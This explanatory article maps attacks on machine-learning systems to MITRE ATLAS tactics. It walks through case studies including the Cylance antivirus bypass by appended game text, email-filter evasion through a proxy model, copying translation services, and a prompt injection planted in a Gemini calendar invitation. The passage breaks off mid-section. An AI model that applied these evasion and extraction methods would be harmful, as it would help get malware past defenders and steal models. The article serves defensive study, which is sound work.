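# The Stages of Attacks on Machine-Learning Systems, Mapped to MITRE Tactics

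## How an attack on a machine-learning system is divided into tactics

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Email providers use models to filter messages, antivirus companies to recognise malicious files, and public agencies to check faces against identity documents. An attack on such a system is an attempt to make the model give wrong answers, to copy it, to access the data behind it, or to misuse the software and computers around it.

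Security analysts break attacks on machine-learning systems into stages, as they do with ordinary computer intrusions. Their standard reference for ordinary intrusions is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE also maintains a catalogue for AI, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which it describes as complementary to ATT&CK (MITRE, 2023). ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, and its content comes from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers and red teams, who attack an organisation's systems at its request to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

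### Tactic, technique and procedure

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. A technique is a general method of achieving that goal, and a procedure is the specific steps one attacker took on one occasion.

Suppose an attacker wants a small firm's customer list. The attacker finds the accounts clerk's name on the firm's website and registers a web address that differs by one letter from a regular supplier's. The attacker then sends the clerk a false invoice from this address. When the clerk opens the attachment, a hidden program starts and gives the attacker control of the computer. That evening, the attacker copies the customer list to a rented server.

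In ATT&CK's terms, the attacker went through Reconnaissance (finding the clerk), Resource Development (the web address), Initial Access (the email), Execution (the hidden program) and Exfiltration (the copying). The technique for Initial Access was phishing, which means sending deceptive messages. The procedure was sending this particular invoice from this address to this clerk. Another attacker might send a false parcel notice to a hospital receptionist, which would be a new procedure but the same technique and tactic. The distinction helps defenders because they can prepare for phishing in general, but are unlikely to see the same invoice twice.

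### Terms from machine learning

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Inference means using the trained model on new inputs, as when a filter scores an incoming email.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at inference, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the unmodified model gives a wrong output. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. A poisoning attack corrupts what the model learns from, usually through bad examples in the training data, so the model is faulty before anyone uses it.

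In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue, describes a case in which, according to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. An attacker can also use a copy as a proxy model, testing inputs on it before sending them to the real target.

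An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also knows its internals, such as the parameters. An attacker who steals the model file, or finds that the target is a slightly altered version of a public model, moves from black-box to white-box access or close to it.

Language models introduced another kind of attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker writes instructions into text that the model processes, and the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or document that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. For example, researchers at the security company SafeBreach put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, and Google's Gemini read them when the user asked about upcoming events. In the demonstration,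 Gemini was an agent, a language model with access to tools, and could delete appointments and operate the lights and boiler in the user's home.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

The AI catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft released it with MITRE and with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. A matrix here is a table in which each column lists the techniques for one tactic. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools for securing their machine-learning systems. It had also found that security analysts tended to regard the risk as futuristic. The designers copied ATT&CK's structure so that these analysts would not have to learn a new framework.

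Microsoft's announcement included two observations from the company's own experience that still explain why people describe attacks on models by stage. Attackers combined ordinary methods, such as phishing, with methods aimed at the model. Those who stole a model usually went on to use the copy for evasion. A plain list of attack types would have presented theft and evasion as alternatives and hidden the link between them.

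MITRE launched the catalogue under the name ATLAS in June 2021. MITRE's release note, *June 2021* (2021), reports 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK. By October, the catalogue had 15 case studies, two more than at the launch, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the figures for September 2025, and AICSR's *mitre atlas*, a third-party capture of MITRE's data file, gives those for May 2026.

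| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 (in May) | 68 |

MITRE numbers its case studies from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067 in the July 2026 release, which gives a total of 68 if there are no gaps. EC-Council, a training and certification body, gave a total of 57 in August 2026. That figure fits the catalogue in the spring, before MITRE added eleven cases in June and July.

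The MITRE ATLAS catalogue took more than four years to grow from 13 cases to 33, then doubled in about ten months. Growth sped up partly because there were more attacks and partly because more people were cataloguing them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which companies including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped MITRE add over 20 case studies and over 45 techniques and sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique). MITRE also moved to monthly releases. The catalogue's growth therefore doesn't measure how often people attack AI systems.

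The number of tactics dipped to 15 because MITRE first imported the ATT&CK tactics unchanged and later replaced them with its own versions in stages. According to the creation dates in the July 2026 file, it created ten in January 2022, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. The total presumably fell to 12 in 2022 and then climbed back. When comparing old cases with new ones, a tactic may be missing from an early account because ATLAS did not include it at the time, although MITRE has since recoded some of the early cases.

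### The sixteen tactics

The table follows the order of the columns in the July 2026 matrix. Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the two in bold exist only in ATLAS.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's use of AI, for instance from papers, patents and company blogs |
| Resource Development | Obtain or build what the attack needs, such as accounts, data, tools or computing power |
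| Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the system that contains the model |
| **AI Model Access** | Reach the model through its interface, a product built on it, its files or its physical surroundings |
| Execution | Make code or instructions of the attacker's choosing run |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold, for instance by leaving poisoned data or an altered model behind |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain wider permissions than the first foothold gave |
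| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection, including by fooling a detector that is itself a model |
| Credential Access | Steal passwords, keys and other proofs of identity |
| Discovery | Find out what the system contains and how it works |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems, such as a store of models or a training pipeline |
| Collection | Gather the model files, data or documents worth having |
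| **AI Attack Staging** | Prepare the attack on this particular model, for instance by training a proxy or crafting inputs |
| Command and Control | Communicate with the systems already under the attacker's control |
| Exfiltration | Take data or a model out of the victim's control |
| Impact | Cause the final harm, such as wrong decisions, fraud, lost service or wasted resources |

AI Model Access is easy to confuse with Initial Access. In the earlier example, the attacker had to break into the clerk's computer before using it, but many models are open to the public, and anyone with an account can send them inputs. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes how the borrowed tactics relate to the new ones: "ATT&CK gets you to the model. ATLAS attacks it." If the model is a public service, the attacker can skip the ATT&CK step. Access can also be physical, and sometimes the attacker only has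 to stand in front of a camera whose pictures go to a model.

AI Attack Staging covers work that the victim may never see. An attacker can train a proxy model and test inputs on it using their own computers, and MITRE notes that such offline preparation is difficult to mitigate. The victim's records may contain no sign of the attack until the finished input arrives.

MITRE's matrix lists the poisoning of training data under Persistence because a corrupted dataset or model remains useful to the attacker after the first intrusion. It lists prompt injection under Execution. An instruction to a language model, even one written in ordinary sentences, acts like a command on a conventional computer.

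Older documents call the two AI tactics ML Model Access and ML Attack Staging. A November 2024 copy of the ATLAS data at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, still has the label "ml-attack-staging". MITRE last edited the entry for AI Attack Staging on 9 April 2025, so it had introduced the new name by that day. The entry for AI Model Access has a later edit date, in October 2025, which alone doesn't show whether that tactic was also renamed by April. But ten other tactics have the same April date, so MITRE probably renamed both at the same time. The definition of Persistence still uses the old abbreviation, in the phrase "modified ML artifacts".

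### Maturity labels

Since September 2025 MITRE has also labelled techniques by the evidence behind them. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked on a realistic AI system in a red-team or similar exercise, and Realized if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the matrix by these labels, so a defender with little time can look first at the techniques attackers have already used.

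The labels describe the evidence for a technique, not its difficulty. Any attacker can read a journal, but MITRE rates searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target as only Feasible. It rates the same search in pre-print repositories, where researchers post papers before publication, as Demonstrated. A single incident can be enough for MITRE to give a technique the top label, Realized, so the label doesn't imply that the technique is common. The label also applies to each technique separately, so a researcher's exercise may consist largely of Realized techniques even if no one has used that combination against a real victim.

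### What a case study looks like

Each ATLAS case study opens with a summary and fixed fields for the type, actor, target and date. The type is either Incident, for an attack by a hostile party, or Exercise, for a demonstration. One recent header describes a March 2025 exercise in which researchers at the security firm Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos application for Android. Exercises are frequent in the catalogue and account for ten of the eleven cases that MITRE added in June and July 2026.

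The numbered steps that follow each have a short description, a tactic, a technique and a pointer to the next step. Case AML.CS0008, an exercise against the email filter of the security company ProofPoint, is short enough to show in full.

| Step | What the researchers did | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Noticed that the filter left its model's scores in the hidden headers of emails | Discovery | Discover AI Model Outputs |
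| 1 | Sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
| 2 | Trained a working copy of the model on the emails and scores | AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model |
| 3 | Searched the copy for the features that raised or lowered a score | AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data |
| 4 | Wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably | Impact | Evade AI Model |

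The tactic column lists the attack's stages in order: Discovery, AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging (twice) and Impact. It also shows how the researchers used one weakness to exploit the next. They had only black-box access, but the scores in the headers gave them much more information than a verdict of "delivered" or "blocked", and they needed that detail to train the copy.

The final step shows how one technique can serve several tactics. MITRE codes Evade AI Model as Initial Access in the case of a fraudster who used forged driving licences to pass ID.me's identity check, because the deception gave access to the benefits system. It chose Impact when a red team altered a picture until a model misread it, since the misreading was itself the goal. When researchers got malicious files past Kaspersky's antivirus model, MITRE chose Defense Evasion. The last step of the ProofPoint exercise might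 equally have been coded that way, as the filter is also a security product. Whoever codes a case must judge the attacker's goal, and two careful people could judge it differently.

### Why the columns are not a timetable

The matrix runs from Reconnaissance on the left to Impact on the right, but real attacks do not follow it step by step. In 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package named "torchtriton" to a public software library, where it displaced a component of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch. ATLAS codes that case (AML.CS0015) in three steps: Initial Access, Collection and Exfiltration. Both AI tactics are missing because the attacker never dealt with a model.

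Microsoft's red-team exercise against its own Azure service (AML.CS0010) is longer and follows the matrix's column order less closely. The team moved through Reconnaissance (column 1), Initial Access (3), Collection (12), Exfiltration (15), AI Attack Staging (13), AI Model Access (4), AI Attack Staging again (13) and Impact (16). It took the model file out of the network before it first queried the running service. That order is sensible for an attacker who wants to prepare in private, although the matrix lists AI Model Access before Exfiltration.

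A case study lists the stages of an attack in the order in which an analyst describes them, which usually, but not always, matches the order of events. In the MathGPT case (AML.CS0016), which involved a website that used a language model to write and run code for mathematics problems, Initial Access comes fifth, after AI Model Access, Execution and AI Attack Staging. The attacker did nothing new at that step, which records the conclusion that the earlier trials had shown prompt injection to be a way in.

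### The split of Defense Evasion

ATLAS borrows most of its tactics from ATT&CK, including Defense Evasion. On 28 April 2026, MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK, which divided Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in the part that covers company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). That part now has 15 tactics.

Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) distinguishes Stealth from Defense Impairment by the attacker's intent. Under Stealth, the attacker blends in with normal activity while the security tools keep running and miss the threat. Under Defense Impairment, the attacker disables the tools, deletes or alters logs, or interferes with multi-factor authentication. Some techniques appear under both. SCYTHE, another security company, supported the change, saying that the single category had made it harder for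 defenders to set priorities.

As of its July 2026 release, ATLAS had not made the same change. It still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, cross-referenced to ATT&CK's TA0005, which is now the number for Stealth. That cross-reference happens to suit attacks that deceive a detector, because a malware detection model that misclassifies a malicious file as harmless is still running and has only missed the file. It suits attacks on agents less well. An attacker who rewrites an agent's configuration to remove a safeguard is impairing a defence, but ATLAS lists that technique under Defense Evasion too, as well as under Persistence.

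ATT&CK now covers some techniques that used to appear only in ATLAS. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, kept the 15 tactics and added techniques that MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) calls AI-focused and AI-enabled. These include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese trade report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). An analyst who finds a hijacked agent can now code parts of the attack in either catalogue.

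### NIST's way of sorting attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks differently, by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft published on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, keeps this arrangement from the final edition (NIST, 2025). The draft concentrates on agents, for which NIST (2026) announced a separate index of attacks, and uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI".

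In NIST's taxonomy, a stage is a phase in the model's life, while in ATLAS it is a part of the attack. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* gives the taxonomy's main division in its 2025 edition as the training phase and the phase after deployment. An intrusion may pass through a dozen ATLAS stages while the model stays in deployment.

CADE lists the attacker's objectives in the 2025 taxonomy as breaking availability (the system stops working properly), violating integrity (it gives wrong results) and compromising privacy (it reveals sensitive data). Under this taxonomy, the ProofPoint exercise is an attack on the integrity of a deployed model by people with black-box knowledge. That description is correct and lets an engineer look up defences suited to that class of attack. But it doesn't distinguish the exercise, in which the attackers collected scores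 and trained a copy of the model, from repeatedly rewriting a single email until the filter let it through.

The ATLAS coding makes the two attacks easy to tell apart, because the second has no proxy model and almost no staging. It covers the attacker's knowledge less well because it has no separate field for it, so readers of the ProofPoint steps have to infer from the descriptions that the researchers never saw the model's parameters.

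## The Cylance malware detector, 2019

On 18 July 2019, the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to get most malicious files past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied mainly on a machine-learning model. The firm's researchers copied text from a harmless program and added it to known malware, which the product then classified as harmless. They chose Cylance because its product was easy to obtain and the company was a leading vendor in the field. MITRE lists the work as an exercise (AML.CS0003).

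### The attacker's problem

A detector of this kind examines a file without running it. It measures properties of the file, such as the number of sections or the date in its header, and turns them into a list of numbers called features. The model then computes a score from the features. Let *x* be the file, φ(*x*) its features and *s* the malice score, and suppose that the detector blocks every file whose score reaches a threshold θ. The attacker starts with a file *x* that the detector blocks and needs a changed file *x*′ such that

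*s*(φ(*x*′)) < θ and *b*(*x*′) = *b*(*x*),

where *b* stands for what the program does when it runs. Cylance's own scores ran the other way, from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless, so *s* is Cylance's score with the sign reversed.

The condition on *b* is hard even to check, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines *x*′ as equivalent to *x* if both give the same results on every test in a chosen set.

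An attacker who alters an image has an easier task. The model takes in the pixel values more or less directly, so an attacker who knows its parameters can calculate which small change to each pixel would move the score fastest. Any pixel values within the permitted range still form an image, so the attacker mainly has to keep the change small enough to go unnoticed.

Changing a few bytes of a program may stop it from running. *Against All Odds* (2020) explains that the attacker has to change the file, but the model works on the file's features, and the two don't correspond one to one. An attacker may calculate a list of features that would pass but find no working program that has them. An edit made to change one feature often changes others too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The attacker usually has to search among edits known to leave the program's behaviour intact.

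But programs also give the attacker a freedom that images don't, because a program can grow by megabytes and still work, while an image has to look unchanged. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, notes that Windows ignores data appended to the end of a program when it loads the file. Anything the attacker puts there therefore satisfies the condition on *b*, so the attacker only has to find content that lowers the malice score.

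Pierazzi and colleagues add the requirements that the changed file look plausible to a human analyst and that the change survive simple clean-up before the model runs. *REPLICANT* (2026) still lists both. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a paper on Android malware, argues that neither should be a strict requirement, because no machine-learning malware detector carries out the supposedly trivial clean-up and no one has tested plausibility. The Cylance bypass supports that argument. An analyst would probably find a block of text from an unrelated program at the end of a file odd, but the product scored the file without removing the block or involving an analyst.

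### From patents to a bypass

MITRE divides the attack into six steps, each under a different tactic: Reconnaissance, AI Model Access, Discovery, Resource Development, AI Attack Staging and Defense Evasion.

For Reconnaissance, the researchers used Cylance's patent filings and public talks. One of these described the engine as an ensemble, a group of models working together, and the researchers found a component with a matching name in the product's code. By their own account, they were already examining the product by then, so Reconnaissance is the first tactic in the mapping even though it did not happen first.

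AI Model Access required only a copy of the product. The product scored files on the customer's own computer, so the model came with the installation. Cylance had encrypted the model file, but the product had to decrypt it to work, and the researchers could follow how it did so. This gave them something close to white-box access, though they had started with only the access of an ordinary customer. If the model had run only on Cylance's servers, they would have had to work from its outputs.

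In the Discovery step, the researchers found that with detailed logging switched on, the product recorded a numerical score for each file as well as the verdict. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, scored −852. As in the ProofPoint exercise, the score was more useful than the verdict because the researchers could see whether a change helped even while the product still blocked the file.

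Most of the work fell under Resource Development. The researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that they could call its scoring component directly, which let them test files as often as they liked. The component reduced each file to 7,000 features and combined these into one score in three successive calculations. Going through thousands of features by hand looked hopeless until the researchers noticed that many depended only on which pieces of text the file contained. Text is easy to add to a program, whereas a feature such as the number of sections is hard to change without breaking something.

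The researchers still needed to know which text would help. The product had a separate list of exceptions, a few dozen families of programs that it would accept or reject regardless of the main model's score. One entry was named after a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had once had false alarms on this game and had later retrained the main model to accept it, leaving the model biased towards the game's text.

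MITRE attributes the bypass to the exception list overriding the main model. According to Skylight Cyber's researchers, the weakness was in the main model, and the list only gave them the clue. They considered imitating a listed program but rejected the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to modify. A defender who relied on MITRE's account might remove the exception list and leave the main model's bias in place.

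AI Attack Staging was then quick. The researchers bought the game, extracted its text and added it to the end of the altered Mimikatz file, which raised the file's score from −852 to 999. They then cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by comparing the text with the list of fragments that the model used. They needed no optimisation algorithm, although they had the model's parameters and could have tried one.

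For Defense Evasion, the researchers ran modified malware files on virtual machines protected by the product. The malware passed the model and still worked, as an attacker would need, and none of the product's other protections caught it while it ran.

An attacker who had the finished block of text could also skip the first four stages and apply it to any malicious program. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, warned in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method, because they didn't have to rewrite the malware. A bypass could also stay useful for a long time. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, said the company retrained its models only about every six months, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is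 'Goodware'* (2019).

### Test results

The researchers first tried the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and all ten passed. They then tried 384 malicious files downloaded from online collections. The change raised these files' average score from −920 to 630, and about 84% of them passed, Vice reported. When the block was added several times to the same file, the average rose to 750 and 340 files (88.54%) passed.

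Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that the method had a lower success rate, 50%, in the company's internal tests. The two sides may have used different files or a different version of the text. The gap makes little difference to a defender, because an attacker with a copy of the product can test each file privately and send only those that pass. The centre likewise concluded that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate.

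The researchers expected the same process to work on other products that relied purely on AI, but they tested none. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, it was unclear which products relied purely on AI.

### Cylance's fix

Cylance learned of the problem on the day it became public, because the researchers had gone to the press without contacting the company. BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance that year, replied three days later. It disputed the word "universal" and said the technique bypassed one anti-malware component in certain circumstances (BlackBerry, 2019).

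For the fix, BlackBerry added checks to the feature-extraction software to detect tampering before the model computed a score, changed the model to detect when some features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. All three changes address the main model and its inputs, which fits the researchers' explanation better than MITRE's.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working and to make similar bypasses harder to find. It also thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits an attacker more than the structure of images does. It advised makers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside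 machine learning.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to attack the updated version. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs modified common malware using the published technique and some others, and that the machine-learning component detected every variant. This is modest evidence that the fix held, because BlackBerry had requested the test and the announcement does not give the number of samples. On 7 September, a day after the announcement and seven weeks after the bypass was disclosed, Skylight Cyber reported that it still worked on Cylance's home product, Smart Antivirus. The two results are compatible because SE Labs had tested the business product.

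### Shorter routes at Palo Alto Networks

Two 2020 exercises by researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, also end in Defense Evasion. Both concern malware that is already running and has to contact its operator. In AML.CS0000 the detector looks for these command-and-control messages in web traffic, and in AML.CS0001 it examines domain names. Some malware generates many domain names and tries them until it finds its operator's server, so that defenders can't cut it off by blocking one address. The names often look random, and a model can learn to recognise them.

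| Step | Cylance | Malware traffic | Generated domain names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance: read patents and talks | Reconnaissance: found a paper on detecting malicious web addresses | Reconnaissance: searched for papers on detecting generated names |
| 2 | AI Model Access: obtained the product | Resource Development: acquired about 60 million packet headers | Resource Development: acquired a public detector |
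| 3 | Discovery: read scores in the log | AI Attack Staging: trained a detector | Resource Development: devised a way to alter names |
| 4 | Resource Development: worked out the scoring | AI Attack Staging: altered the headers | AI Attack Staging: produced altered names |
| 5 | AI Attack Staging: added harmless text | AI Attack Staging: tested and adjusted them | AI Attack Staging: tested them |
| 6 | Defense Evasion | Defense Evasion | Defense Evasion |

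MITRE codes all three attacks as six steps, but the Palo Alto teams used only four tactics. They had no AI Model Access or Discovery step because each team worked on its own copy of a detector. The traffic team trained one and the domain-name team took a published one, so neither had to reverse-engineer a product to learn how it scored inputs.

The traffic team's model caught about 99% of malicious traffic and raised false alarms on about 0.01% of harmless traffic. It flagged known malware messages with over 99% confidence. After the researchers removed some header fields that such messages don't normally need, the model classified the altered messages as harmless with over 80% confidence. The malware could still communicate without those fields, just as Cylance's test files still worked with text appended, because in both cases the malware didn't depend on the part that was altered.

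The domain-name team tested its public detector on about 50 million names from 64 malware families. The detector recognised more than 70% of the names in only 16 families, so it was a weak defence against the other 48 even without any attempt at evasion. Inserting one short string into each name brought the detection rate for all 16 families below 25%.

The shorter route is less certain to work. MITRE names Palo Alto's detection systems as the targets, but the steps it lists describe tests on stand-ins. An input that fools a stand-in may fail against the real detector, which was trained on different data. The traffic team had reason to expect similar results because its model resembled the company's production model in training data and performance. An outsider wouldn't have known about that resemblance and would have needed access to the target, either to check whether the input worked or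 to train a closer copy from the target's outputs, as researchers did with translation services in 2020.

### Detectors in 2026

Ponte and colleagues trained 30 research models on the same files to detect Windows malware, then attacked them with methods that preserve a program's behaviour. The attacks changed or inserted anything from a few bytes to several megabytes, including sections copied from harmless programs, much as in the Cylance bypass. The attacker had black-box access and could make up to 500 queries per attack. The robustness score is close to an average detection rate over all sizes of attack, and the best possible score is 1.

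| Model | Accuracy before attack (F1) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT, decision trees on hand-designed features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network that reads the first 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads up to 2 megabytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier applied to files | 0.97 | 0.01 |

F1 falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. A buyer could not have told MalConv from the decision trees by F1 alone, although under attack one kept most of its detection ability and the other lost most of it. BBDnn's result needs some caution, because much of the inserted content may have fallen outside the part of the file that it reads. An attacker who knew this could target the beginning of the file.

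Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features make detectors more robust. Cylance's model also used such features, but its dependence on text made it easy to fool. Robustness seems to depend on how easily an attacker can change the features that carry the most weight, a problem BlackBerry also tried to address with its fix.

Some of the 30 models use a defence that splits a file into pieces, or makes many randomly altered copies, and takes a majority vote. In theory this guarantees resistance to small changes. In the benchmark, every version of BBDnn with this defence did worse than the plain model, even though these versions had the advantage of facing attacks designed against other models. The best scored 0.62. Ponte and colleagues suggest that inserting harmless content changes enough votes to alter the result.

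Results on commercial products vary much more. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) collects figures from earlier studies of Windows malware. In a 2024 study by Kozák and colleagues, an average of 2.31% of files evaded leading antivirus engines, while Lucas and colleagues reported up to 85% in 2021. The gap doesn't show that products improved by that much, because the studies used different attacks and compared an average with a maximum. The 2024 attack also succeeded more often against a decision-tree model (53.84%) than against MalConv (11.41%), the reverse of the order in *EXE-Bench*, so a detector's robustness score applies only to the kinds of attack used to measure it.

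Adversarial training, in which developers add evasive samples to the training data, has the best record of any defence. *REPLICANT* describes it as one of the few that have consistently held up in tests. It is also slow. Ponte and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because the fastest published method took 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, whereas the decision-tree model trains in four minutes once its features are ready.

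## Machine-translation services copied and then fooled, 2020

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained copies, or proxy models, of Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran, then used them to find sentences that the real services would mistranslate. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, received only a translation for each sentence they submitted, and they trained the proxy models on those translations. They had no score showing how close an attack was to working, and they couldn't install the services' models on their own computers, whereas Skylight Cyber's team had installed Cylance's.

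MITRE lists the work as an exercise (AML.CS0005). PromptRiskDB's *Attack on Machine Translation Services*, a third-party copy of the entry, has nine steps in seven stages.

| Stage | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Read published research on how translation systems are built |
| Resource Development | Collected public text and a standard model design |
| AI Model Access | Sent the text to the services and saved the translations |
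| AI Attack Staging | Trained copies on the saved translations |
| Impact | Showed that an attacker could take the owners' intellectual property this way |
| AI Attack Staging | Searched the copies for inputs that caused errors |
| Impact | Sent those inputs to the real services, which mistranslated many of them |

Staging and Impact both appear twice because copying the translator did harm in itself and also gave the researchers a tool for a second attack. Someone with a good copy can stop paying the owner's fees or launch a rival service, so the attack could have ended there. The researchers then used the copy to attack the original. The attackers in the ProofPoint exercise also trained a copy and then attacked the original, but MITRE listed no Impact between those two steps. A copy of an email filter's scoring model has less commercial value, which may be why MITRE treated it only as a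 tool.

### How the copying worked

The researchers used model extraction. They sent English sentences to a translation service and trained the copy on those sentences paired with the service's German translations, which they treated as correct even when they were wrong.

A translation model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let *x* be an English sentence, *y₁*, *y₂*, … the tokens of the service's translation, and θ the copy's parameters. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

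*L*(θ) = − Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*; θ),

where the sum runs over every token of every saved translation. The loss is high when the copy gives a low probability to the token that the service chose, and it would reach zero if the copy predicted every token with certainty.

This is a variant of distillation, a common method in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". A developer who owns the teacher can usually train the student on the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. The Berkeley team had only the tokens that the services output. But a translation contains much more information than an antivirus verdict, because each token is one of thousands of possible tokens.

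Before attacking the real services, the researchers practiced on their own translation models. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. Their target scored 34.6. A copy with the same design, trained on the target's translations of the same source sentences, scored 34.4. A copy with a different design, trained on three times as much text from another field, still scored 33.8. An attacker therefore needs to know little about how the owner built the target, which makes Reconnaissance less important here than in the Cylance attack.

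The rehearsal also showed that a copy could learn faster from the target's translations than the target had learned from human ones. Wallace and colleagues think this is because machine translations are simpler.

### Quality and cost of the copies

To attack the real services, the researchers used about 4.5 million English sentences from WMT14, a public dataset. Unusually good translations would have suggested that the companies had trained on these sentences, so the researchers checked for them and found none. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-German translation.

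| Test | Model | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| TED talks | Service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| TED talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The copies scored within 0.5 points of the originals on news, the kind of text the researchers had trained them on, and within 0.9 points on talks. From Nepali to English, where good training data is scarce, Google scored 22.1, its copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. Copying saved the most effort there, because the attacker had no comparable public system to start from.

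The English sentences contained about 641 million characters. At the official prices, translating them would have cost $12,803 at Google or $6,000 at Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a program could instead enter the sentences into a service's free web page for about $10. The program would need five seconds per sentence, or 6,207 hours in all, on the cheapest rented computers, but an attacker could divide the work among many machines. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy. The $10 estimate also assumes the service allows millions of free queries, although many public translation pages had no limit at the time.

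### Searching the copy for errors

The researchers had white-box access to their copies, so they could calculate which changes to an input would push the output towards a chosen error. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so the attacker has to replace whole tokens. But the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attacker can use those numbers to estimate the effect of a replacement.

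Let *e* be the embedding of the current token and *e*′ that of a possible replacement. The researchers defined an attack loss that falls as the copy gets closer to making the desired error. If *g* is the gradient of this loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) at *e*, then

change in loss ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*.

The program computes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the sentence. The estimate is rough, so the program runs the 50 most promising replacements for each position through the copy, keeps the best one overall and starts again. This takes many trials, but they all run on the attacker's own computers.

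The researchers tested four kinds of attack. In a targeted flip, a small edit changes one chosen word of the translation into another. For example, when they changed 100°F to 102°F in an English sentence, Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. The "malicious nonsense" attack garbles a sentence as much as possible without changing its translation, so meaningless English can produce a threat in German. The other two attacks each use a fixed phrase that can be added to almost any text. One spoils the translation, and the other makes the service leave out whatever follows the phrase.

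Wallace and colleagues recall that police arrested a man after a machine translated his Arabic Facebook post, which meant "good morning", as "attack them". That error was accidental, but an attacker could deliberately look for similar ones.

### Results on the real services

The researchers tried the first two attacks on 200 sentences. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful against the copy that also worked on the real service.

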